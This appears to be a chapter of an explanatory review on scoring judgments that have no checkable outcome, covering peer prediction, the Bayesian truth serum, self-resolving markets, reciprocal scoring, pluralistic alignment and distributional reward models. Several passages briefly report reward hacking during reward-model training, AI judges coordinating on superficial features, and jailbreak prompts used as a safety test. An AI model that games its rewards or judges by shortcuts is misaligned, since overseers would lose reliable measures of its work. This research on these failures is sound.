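4. The organiser scores this probability with a strictly proper rule, using the reference rater's actual report as the outcome.

With the log score, a rater who reports *a* when the reference rater reports *b* receives

ln g(b | a),

where g(b | a) is the probability of *b* that the organiser calculated from *a*.

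In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are of high quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of those and with 45% of the rest. After a bad experience, the chance that the next buyer has a good one is 0.54, and after a good experience it is 0.71. A buyer with a bad experience would therefore lie under agreement pay, since 0.54 is more than half. Under the new method, the buyer's expected scores are

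honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Lying now lowers the buyer's expected score by 0.06, because the organiser enters a forecast of 0.71 for someone who believes the probability is 0.54. Buyers don't have to calculate any of this. They only have to trust that the organiser does it correctly and that the reference rater is honest. If everyone else reports honestly, nobody gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

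A buyer who tries the product and reports honestly averages −0.632, only slightly better than the −0.656 average for saying "good" without trying it. If trying the product takes $1 worth of effort, the organiser has to multiply every score by at least 42 to make trying it worthwhile. Miller and colleagues point out that multiplying the scores does not weaken the incentive to be honest, and that a large enough multiple can also outweigh a bribe.

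The proof assumes that the raters' experiences are independent given the product's quality, that raters care only about their average pay, and that they accept the organiser's probabilities. The last assumption fails for a reviewer who has found the buried mistake in the fluent memo. The organiser puts the chance that another reviewer approves at 0.62 after an approval and 0.38 after a rejection, but this reviewer knows that nine in ten colleagues will approve. Approving the memo then has an expected score of −0.53 and rejecting it −0.92, so the reviewer expects to earn more by approving a memo they know is unsound. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report such private knowledge as well, which here would require the reviewer to say both that the memo is unsound and that it will fool most people.

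### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The organiser can ask the respondents for the probabilities instead of supplying them. In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, in which each person gives an answer and predicts how everybody else will answer.

Let x_j be the share of people who give answer j, and let y_j be the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. Somebody who chooses answer k and predicts shares p_j receives

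ln(x_k / y_k) + w Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term measures the accuracy of the person's prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses a positive weight, w.

Suppose the memo's ten reviewers also predict the vote. The seven who approve it expect 62% approval, and the three who reject it expect 38%. The geometric means of the ten predictions are 0.535 for approval and 0.440 for rejection. Approval is more common than predicted, so reviewers who approve score ln(0.7/0.535) = 0.27, while those who reject score ln(0.3/0.440) = −0.38.

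The three dissenters lost, but rejecting the memo was still their best choice. Each treated their own opinion as evidence of what others thought, and so expected 62% to reject the memo. They also knew that reviewers who liked it would predict far fewer rejections, so rejection seemed likely to be more common than the average prediction. Approvers reason the same way about approval. Joining an expected majority brings no advantage, because everyone's predictions already account for it.

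The reviewer who found the buried mistake scores much better under the truth serum than under the 2005 method. Suppose one reviewer in ten finds it and correctly predicts 10% rejections, while the other nine predict 5%. The first term is then 0.62 for rejecting the memo and −0.05 for approving it. A minority that knows something can score higher than the majority if the majority underestimates how many people know it. If all ten reviewers predicted 10% rejections, the first term would be zero for both answers.

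Prelec's proof needs a fixed list of answers and many respondents who start from the same prior belief and draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Later versions work with two or three people. The assumption of a shared prior is a harder problem, since Lehmann notes that people in public datasets start from very different priors. Each person's two answers together reveal their prior, so researchers could easily test the assumption, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

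### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

The proofs for the 2005 method and the truth serum show that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. If every reviewer approves every memo unread, a reviewer who does otherwise may lose money. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same empty report and nobody gains by reporting differently.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed making such patterns worthless by using several tasks. Two reviewers both read one memo, and each also reads another memo that the partner does not. With each bracket counting 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, a reviewer's pay is

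[same verdict on the shared memo] − [same verdict on the two unshared memos].

The second bracket measures how often the two reviewers would agree by chance. Honest reviewers agree on 62% of shared memos and 50% of pairs of unshared memos, so they score 0.12 on average. Reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score 0.

| Scheme | Average pay if everyone is honest | Average pay if everyone approves unread |
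|---|---|---|
| Pay for agreement | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2005 method with the log score | −0.66 | −0.48 |
| Truth serum with w = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.12 | 0 |

Under the first two schemes, reviewers earn more by not reading. The truth serum's payments sum to zero when w is 1, so the average reviewer gains nothing from honesty. With a smaller w, honest reviewers earn more than those who approve everything, but they would earn the same if they all swapped yes and no. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) repairs the 2005 method by adjusting its payments, partly through the choice of scoring rule, so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other.

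Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme works for yes-or-no verdicts. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended it to longer lists of answers with Correlated Agreement. This scheme counts two answers as agreeing if people give that pair on the same task more often than they would by chance, so "good" and "excellent" might count as a match. The organiser again subtracts the matches between unrelated tasks. Under their assumptions, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than honest reporting, and uninformative equilibria give a lower one.

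These schemes need several tasks that look alike in advance, and people who treat them all the same way. The schemes also assume that reviewers can coordinate only on their honest opinions. If half the memos are long, reviewers could agree to approve the long ones and reject the rest. They would match on every shared memo and on half of the unshared pairs, so each would earn 0.5, four times the pay for honest work, by looking only at the page count. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for a constant answer, but reviewers can still earn money by coordinating on any feature they can all see. AI judges trained on similar data may coordinate on many such features without arranging to.

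### A market that settles on its own last forecast

A question such as whether a deal amounts to permanent peace has no pool of similar tasks to compare it with. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their self-resolving market for single questions like this. The market also combines people's information into one forecast, while the earlier schemes leave that step to the organiser.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. Somebody who moved the forecast from p₀ to p receives

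r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

This is the improvement in the log score when the question settles at r. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead. To get an average of T scored forecasters, the organiser sets the probability of stopping after each report at 1/(T + k). With an average of 40 scored forecasters and ten on flat pay, that probability would be 0.02.

Because stopping is random, nobody knows they are last. If everyone knew who would be last, that person would have no later report to be scored against, and so no incentive to be honest. Anyone whose pay depended on that person's honesty would then lose their incentive too. Miller and colleagues had noticed that incentives in a chain of raters can fail this way, from the last rater back to the first.

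The flat fee deals with a different temptation, which is to mislead the person whose forecast determines your pay. Srinivasan and colleagues imagine a market at 0.5 where the first forecaster's evidence could justify either 0.49 or 0.99, and it turns out to justify 0.49. The second forecaster has almost no information and will believe whatever the first one reports. Under the plain log score against the second forecast, an honest report of 0.49 gets about −0.693. A report of 0.99 gets about −0.055, because the second forecaster then also believes 0.99, and two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

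The forecaster gains less from the lie if many people with their own evidence report between it and the final forecast, because their evidence gradually outweighs it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between a forecaster's honest belief and the final forecast that the forecaster should expect. If reviewers are as accurate as the memo's, each additional one multiplies this limit by 0.86. The limit is still 22 percentage points with ten reviewers, and it takes 32 to bring it below one point. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer reviewers might be enough in practice, but the memo's panel is much too small to rely on it.

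Two of the proof's assumptions matter most for contested questions. The first is conditional independence: once the hidden fact is known, one person's evidence gives no further information about another's. When this holds, later forecasters bring fresh evidence that can outweigh an earlier lie or mistake. But if they will all miss the same error in the memo, adding forecasters only pushes r further toward the wrong answer.

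The other assumption is that forecasters share a common prior. They can work out what evidence lies behind an earlier report only if they know its author's prior. A forecast of 0.9 could come from strong evidence or from somebody who trusts all memos. A common prior also ensures that people expect later forecasts to equal their own on average. A forecaster who thinks everyone else starts out too optimistic expects r to end up too high, and so has a reason to shade their own report upward.

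### What hangs on the last forecast

If A and B each report after the same earlier forecast, the comparison between them depends only on r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p), which is the log score for settling the memo question at r.

| Final forecast r | Score of A (0.9) | Score of B (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| 0.70 | −0.76 | −0.61 |

A wins whenever r is above about 0.81. As with settling at a probability, the same ten reviews could lead to a final forecast of 0.997 if the last forecaster reports a credence, or 0.7 if they report the share of reviewers who approved.

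A bigger worry is that the last forecaster may have an interest in the answer. If one participant in ten wants the memo approved even at a loss to themselves, there is about a one-in-ten chance that such a person sets everyone's pay. As with settling at the last traded price, other people can profit by correcting the distortion only if the last forecaster agrees with them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would dilute one person's influence, or ending the market with k trusted people, which comes close to naming a judge.

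Their market removes the appeal of repeating the previous forecast. If everybody does so, p equals p₀ and everyone after the first person earns zero. Repeating is still an equilibrium, though, and so is a pattern in which everybody swaps yes and no. One variant they considered has a much worse equilibrium. If each person's reference is the person a fixed, even number of steps later, forecasters can alternate between 0 and 1. Each then completely reverses the previous forecast and exactly matches the reference, which earns an infinite score. Using one final forecast as everybody's reference prevents this.

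Some people doubt that the price in any such market reflects the answer to the question. *Self-resolving*, a guide for people who write prediction-market questions, compares these markets to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that other judges will pick. If no outside information ever affects the payout, nothing ties the price to the question. The guide suggests instead settling subjective questions by a poll, or settling them in the normal way with some random probability and cancelling them otherwise.

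Srinivasan and colleagues would answer that later forecasters know more, so predicting their forecasts is close to predicting the truth. That is persuasive when evidence keeps arriving, as with the question of where a virus came from. It is much weaker for the memo, because all the reviewers already have the full text, and weaker still if they disagree because they apply different standards. In both cases, a later forecast may add only more opinions about what other people think.

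In 2019, Forsell and colleagues reported on a market in which psychologists predicted whether published findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out at the market's own final prices instead of waiting, and no participant objected. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results. Lehmann points out that this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid on the real results.

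### Experiments on uninformative equilibria

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for eliciting beliefs without an outcome to check them against, and considers the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet for science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that participants cannot see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentives are unlikely to work as designed.

The first laboratory test of peer prediction avoided that problem by using a very simple game. In 2014, Gao and colleagues recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each player privately saw one of two signals, reported one of two answers, and was paid based on how that report compared with the other players' reports. The players could see the possible payments and played many rounds. They soon began coordinating on false reports that paid better than honest ones.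 A control group that received fixed pay was more truthful.

The game was unusually easy to exploit, since people could see the payments and had time to learn from one another. Honesty also took no effort, as players only had to repeat a signal they had already seen. That favours fixed pay, whose weakness is that it gives people no reason to do harder work, such as spending an hour checking a memo's figures. Still, Gao and colleagues' result is bad news for organisers who plan to explain the scheme fully and use the same panel repeatedly.

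Peer scores are safer when people don't know about them. Wang and colleagues used such scores to identify the better forecasters from forecasts that people had already made. Once forecasters know that their influence depends on agreeing with their peers in a particular way, the scores may no longer identify the same people.

### Tests of the truth serum

Researchers have tested the truth serum more often, but they have usually told participants only that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It tests whether people believe the promise, and they would respond the same way if their answers were never scored. The promise may also be false, because honest answers earn the most only if others answer honestly and the assumptions about their beliefs hold.

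In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people whether they recognised names, brands and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. Participants paid by their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. This held even when the researchers also paid them a small amount for each item they claimed to recognise. Without the promise about honesty, that payment led people to claim many more invented items, and the promise removed almost all of the increase.

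In another of their experiments, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty paid best. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in 2010, when they asked students to vote on funding a public good. The share voting yes was 40% when the money was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but the students had been told that honesty paid best.

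The best evidence for the scoring itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec made no promise. Participants saw their score after each question and gradually claimed fewer invented items. Feedback helped less in a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, who asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and paid extra for certain results. The promise alone reduced lying, and adding the scores made little difference.

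Baillon, Peker and van der Zee went further in 2025 and explained the payments completely, without hinting that honesty was best. They tested peer betting, in which people in effect bet on how many others will choose an answer. Participants had to say which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. Before answering, they could do unpaid chores to draw marbles from the true box. Those who bet on their peers did more chores than those on flat pay, but fewer than those who bet on the actual box. People who did more chores were also more accurate. In this experiment, peers' answers were a useful but weaker substitute for the actual outcome.

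### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, has produced the most encouraging results so far and is easy for participants to understand. An organiser divides forecasters at random into groups and pays each group by how close its median forecast is to another group's. Medians are usually more accurate than individual forecasts, so a forecaster trying to predict a good group's median has a reason to look for the truth. A single forecaster also has less chance of colluding with the other group.

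Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, a site for research participants, and gave them ten forecasting tasks. They randomly assigned people to flat pay, to a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes, or to reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than flat pay. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those under the proper rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reciprocal scoring group spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the proper rule group.

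The original idea was for participants to predict one another, but in the trial they predicted superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The researchers scored the superforecasters against the real outcomes, so the reference group's forecasts were tied to the facts, and participants had good reason to think that the group knew more than they did. Lehmann doubts that the result carries over to two groups of equal skill, or to experts whose private knowledge the other group's median is unlikely to reflect. Knowing about the buried mistake in the memo would be private knowledge of this kind.

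In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and both varied widely between policies. Nobody can check such counterfactual estimates, so we can't tell from the teams' agreement whether they were right. Two teams might agree only because they had read the same studies.

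The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring on questions that would take too long to resolve. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions at once. After months of debate, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, and the median expert on the risks gave it 6%. A forecast of 6% therefore gets a better log score than a forecast of 1% if the reference is the experts' median, but a worse one if the reference is the superforecasters' median.

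## Score against the whole spread of judgments

The organisers of the extinction tournament could have asked for a forecast of everyone's answers instead of choosing between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. For the memo, forecasters would predict how the ten reviewers divide, and the organiser would score them against all ten reviews, so nobody would have to decide whether the memo is sound.

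### The case for keeping disagreement

Supporters of this approach think many questions of value or interpretation have no single right answer. If three reviewers reject the memo because they worry more about legal risk than the other seven do, that difference is worth recording and predicting.

The argument took shape among researchers who pay people to label data for machine learning. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) proposed that the labels many people give to the same sentence show the range of reasonable readings, and called these collected labels "crowd truth". They also hold that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and depends mostly on agreement. The scoring method doesn't need such a strong premise, since a pollster can predict how voters will divide on a tax without deciding whether the tax is fair.

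In 2023, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile called for a "perspectivist turn" in how researchers build the answers that models are trained on. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers still treat human disagreement as technical noise.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to AI models that serve people with different values, and distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect many views. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers together. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population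 does, so a model matched to the ten reviewers would tell seven users in ten that the memo is sound and the other three that it isn't. This is useful for simulating a survey but would be a strange way to give advice.

### Engineers and lawyers

Suppose that six of the memo's reviewers are engineers and four are lawyers. All six engineers approved it, but only one lawyer did. Forecaster B, who gave 0.7 for every reviewer, has a mean Brier score of 0.21 over the ten votes. Forecaster C gave 1.0 for each engineer and 0.25 for each lawyer. C scores 0 on the engineers and, on the lawyers,

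(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875,

which makes 0.075 over all ten votes.

Both forecasts imply that 70% of the panel will approve, so an organiser who settled the question at 0.7 would give them the same score. C's advantage of 0.135 comes entirely from knowing how the two professions differ. The remaining 0.075 comes from disagreement among the lawyers, which C did not explain. C's forecast is also more useful to a policymaker, who now knows to ask the lawyers what they object to.

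C deserves the credit only because C named the groups before seeing the votes. Even if profession made no difference, all three rejections would come from lawyers one time in thirty. Someone who had seen the votes could also try dividing the reviewers by age, employer or university, and would have a good chance of finding a split that looks just as impressive.

The better forecast doesn't settle whether to act on the memo. Giving each profession equal weight lowers approval from 0.7 to 0.625, and a panel of nine lawyers and one engineer with the same opinions would lower it to 0.325. The original 0.7 therefore depends partly on whom the organiser invited. A reader should probably listen to the engineers about whether a bridge will hold and to the lawyers about whether the policy is legal, but the votes don't show which question matters more.

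Sorensen and colleagues raise the same problem for general-purpose chatbots, which have no obvious population to match. They also note that a model matched to a population will express harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that social inequalities shape the opinions researchers collect, so a model that copies the distribution of those opinions may reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

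### Scoring a predicted split

An organiser can also ask for a probability for every possible number of approvals, from none to ten, and apply the log score to the probability given to the actual number. This separates forecasters who expect a divided panel from those who expect a unanimous one, whichever way it goes, which settling the question at 0.7 does not do.

| Forecast | Expected approval | Probability of exactly seven approvals | Log score |
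|---|---|---|---|
| B: each reviewer approves independently with probability 0.7 | 70% | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| C: every engineer approves, and each lawyer does so independently with probability 0.25 | 70% | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| D: 65% for ten approvals, 25% for none, and the rest spread evenly | 70% | 0.01 | −4.50 |

Researchers more often ask for the share of people who will give each answer. Let q_j be the share of the panel that gave answer j, and let p_j be the predicted share. The usual score is the cross-entropy,

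−Σ_j q_j log p_j.

This is the average log score over the judges with the sign reversed, and the loss for fractional labels is the version with two answers. A related measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is

Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j),

which is zero when the shares match exactly. The two measures differ by an amount that depends only on the panel, so they rank forecasters of the same panel in the same order.

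Like the squared gap, though, KL divergence makes good forecasts look bad when there are few judges. For a forecaster who correctly says that 70% of all possible reviewers would approve the memo, it averages 0.055 against panels of ten and 0.21 against panels of three. Cross-entropy has no such bias, since it is linear in q. Either measure can still be used to compare forecasters scored on the same panels, but KL divergences are not directly comparable between a dataset with three judges per item and one with ten.

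Some other distance measures reward the wrong forecast. Sorensen and colleagues list the Jensen-Shannon divergence as an option. It is the average of the KL divergences from the forecast and from the panel's shares to the midpoint between them, and it is symmetric and always finite. But if 70% of possible reviewers would approve, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.82 when one reviewer votes and 0.74 when three do, not 0.70. Swapping p and q in the KL formula is worse, because anyone who allowed for dissent then receives an infinite penalty if the panel is unanimous. With 70% approval in the population, 37% of three-person panels would be unanimous.

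No formula can recover an opinion that nobody on the panel holds. A view held by one person in ten is absent from 73% of panels of three and 35% of panels of ten. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites small panels and majority voting as reasons why datasets rarely capture disagreement.

### Reviewers who would accept either answer

A single reviewer might also give two answers, calling the memo sound if the word means "well argued" and unsound if it means "ready to publish". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks make such a reviewer pick one answer, so the other goes unrecorded.

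The memo's seven approvals and three rejections could have come from seven reviewers who accept only "sound" and three who accept only "unsound". They could also have come from four reviewers who accept only "sound" and six who accept either answer and happened to split evenly. In the second case, all ten reviewers find "sound" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions cover reviewers who would accept both answers, for instance by giving them a "maybe" option.

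Developers usually choose the model judge whose ratings agree best with people's. But a model and a person may both consider a comment arguably toxic and still disagree when each must pick one rating. In tests with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by their agreement with these forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing the full sets of ratings that people and models would accept.

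An earlier version of the study compared eight models as judges. Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but came second to last when Guerdan and colleagues used forced ratings. On the fluency of summaries, one measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

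These results depend on an assumption about how often human raters who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate because the raters had given only forced choices. They tried a range of rates based on how the model judges behaved. Forced ratings did more damage at higher rates, but up to about 20% or 30%, choosing judges by KL divergence, weighted by the human shares, worked almost as well as comparing full sets. Developers can measure the human rate for their own task from a small sample, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to correct most of the error.

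### Choosing the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that a predicted split shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. Their answer is to let the developer choose whose opinions count. Their system works as follows:

1. It learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new item, using that person's past ratings and recorded characteristics.
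2. The developer describes a jury of twelve, such as six engineers and six lawyers.
3. The system fills the seats at random with people who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' averages.

The developer can also make the jury depend on the item, with more lawyers for memos about liability. Another function finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. With the memo's approval rates, the expected number of approvals from six engineers and six lawyers is 7.5. Replacing three of the engineers with lawyers lowers it to 5.25, which is less than half. The developer then at least knows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

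Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on ratings of how toxic online comments were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version that knew raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling differences between individuals within the same group. The standard model was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

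It also predicted the average rating of ten-person panels better than the standard model did, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence each person has on a panel of ten. A panel's average rating therefore depends partly on who happened to be on it.

Online moderators were then asked to design juries. The 16 usable juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data and changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury mattered, but not whether the new classifications were better. The jurors are also simulated, and a model trained on a lawyer's earlier reviews might mispredict how that lawyer would judge a kind of memo the lawyer had never seen.

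If a fluent memo contains a mistake that nine reviewers in ten miss, scoring against the whole spread of judgments at least keeps the tenth reviewer's dissent in the data. But the vote alone doesn't show whether that reviewer found the mistake or just disliked the author's style. Jury selection could help, if the developer knows what kind of reviewer catches buried mistakes.

### Reward models that predict a spread

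Even when trained on fractional labels, an ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by moving two rewards closer together. It could therefore give the same reward to a mediocre answer that everybody finds acceptable and a provocative one that people love or hate.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, have the model predict a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

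Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. Either way, the range should reflect what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences raters but that the model cannot see, such as who is judging. More data would not make it disappear.

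They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. They then checked whether the model preferred harmful answers to safe ones on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Scoring an answer "cautiously" means using the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean.

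| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one when scored by the mean. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which penalises answers that one set of raters would like and the other would reject. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people with different values.

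Scoring the memo cautiously, by the bottom of its range, nearly gives its harshest reviewers a veto. That may be right for instructions on making a weapon, but it would let a few lawyers block most policy memos. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a similar method, which reduces rewards where annotators disagree or the model's own estimates vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. But the annotators were simulated, and the tasks were grid worlds and virtual robots, where disagreement could be a warning sign of a faulty reward.

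#### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale

Under the bell-curve formula, comparisons cannot determine the actual size of a reward or of the disagreement about it, however many the developers collect. Suppose two answers have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. A rater prefers the first with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76. The probability would be the same if every mean and standard deviation were ten times larger. As with ordinary rewards, adding a constant to every mean also leaves it unchanged. Fang and colleagues try to solve this problem with their variance-aware reward model.

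Fang and colleagues' solution is to ask two questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least passable and whether it is excellent. These are anchor labels. Let the thresholds be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of yes answers. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose reviewers' judgments of a memo are normally distributed on a scale where 0 is the threshold for "passable" and 1 is the threshold for "excellent". If 98% of reviewers call a memo at least passable and 2% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.24. If 60% call another memo at least passable and 40% call it excellent, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1.97. Reviewers comparing the two memos directly would split evenly, which would not show that only the second memo is divisive.

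In tests with a three-billion-parameter model, adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench. After training on MultiPref, the bell-curve model scored 73.2% without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. With HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%. Results on the human-preference test were less consistent. With MultiPref, an ordinary reward model trained on fractional labels scored 59.3%, while two of the anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, the bell-curve model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, while the anchored versions stayed stable.

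However, the anchor labels in these experiments came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match a stronger judge. The formula requires the share of people who would consider an answer passable, and one model's yes or no is a poor substitute. The experiments show that anchors can make a reward model more accurate, but not that its standard deviation measures disagreement among people.

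### A policy still needs one ranking

Critics of this approach can accept the points about engineers and lawyers and still ask what the AI model should do. Training rewards some outputs more than others, so developers eventually have to turn the spread of opinion into a single ranking. Gordon and colleagues concede that the same problem arises for classifiers, which cannot satisfy every user.

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Ordinary reward models already combine preferences, and developers should know how. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count if there is enough data and raters compare every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

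Suppose the ten reviewers rank three options for the memo. The engineers rank publishing it as it is first, publishing it with a legal warning second, and withholding it third. The lawyers rank publishing it with a warning first, withholding it second, and publishing it as it is third.

| Option | Borda count | Borda count if engineers rank the warning last |
|---|---|---|
| Publish as it is | 0.6 | 0.6 |
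| Publish with a warning | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Withhold | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The warning wins and seems a sensible compromise, although six reviewers in ten would rather publish without one. However, the engineers can get their first choice by pretending to dislike the warning more than they do, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive. Publishing without a warning would also win if withholding the memo were not an option, so the result depends on which alternatives the developers include.

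Changing the voting rule can remove one of these faults but not all of them. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings into one ranking must have at least one of three properties: it can override a unanimous preference, it can rank a pair of options differently because of how people rank other options, or it lets one person dictate the result.

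Rankings also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the poorer users badly need that information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2, but a reward model trained on comparisons will score answers higher when they leave the grant out. No method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Anchor labels add information about strength of preference, but developers would still have to assume that one person's "excellent" means as much as another's.

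Another reply is that a model often doesn't have to choose one view. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three AI answers to questions about local life were acceptable, with three people judging each set. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

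That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people will often accept several answers, but the reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that the answers reflected different viewpoints.

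A model can present such viewpoints side by side. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system used several community-specific models and another model to summarise their answers. Developers still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poor choice could give fringe opinions false balance. Presenting several views also works better for advice than for action. An AI agent can explain why the engineers and the lawyers disagree, but to decide whether to publish the memo, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

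## Score only what can be checked

An organiser who cannot choose between the engineers and the lawyers can also leave the memo question unscored. The organiser would then grade A and B on narrower questions that somebody can answer, such as whether the memo's cost figures match their sources or whether the policy later stays within its budget. AI developers make a similar choice when they train a model only on tasks that a program can grade.

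One reason to score only what can be checked is that bad scores encourage bad habits. A forecaster who spots the fluent memo's buried mistake and reports 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the majority decides the outcome, and learns to stop looking for mistakes. Training with a reward model can reinforce a habit like that thousands of times. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that open-ended writing has no automatic verifier, and that models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

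Scoring only what can be checked also relies on the hope that skill carries over to contested questions. Someone who forecasts budgets and court rulings well has presumably learned to weigh evidence, which should help them judge whether a memo is sound. This is hard to test with human forecasters, because it would require trustworthy scores on the contested questions.

### How annulment changes a forecast

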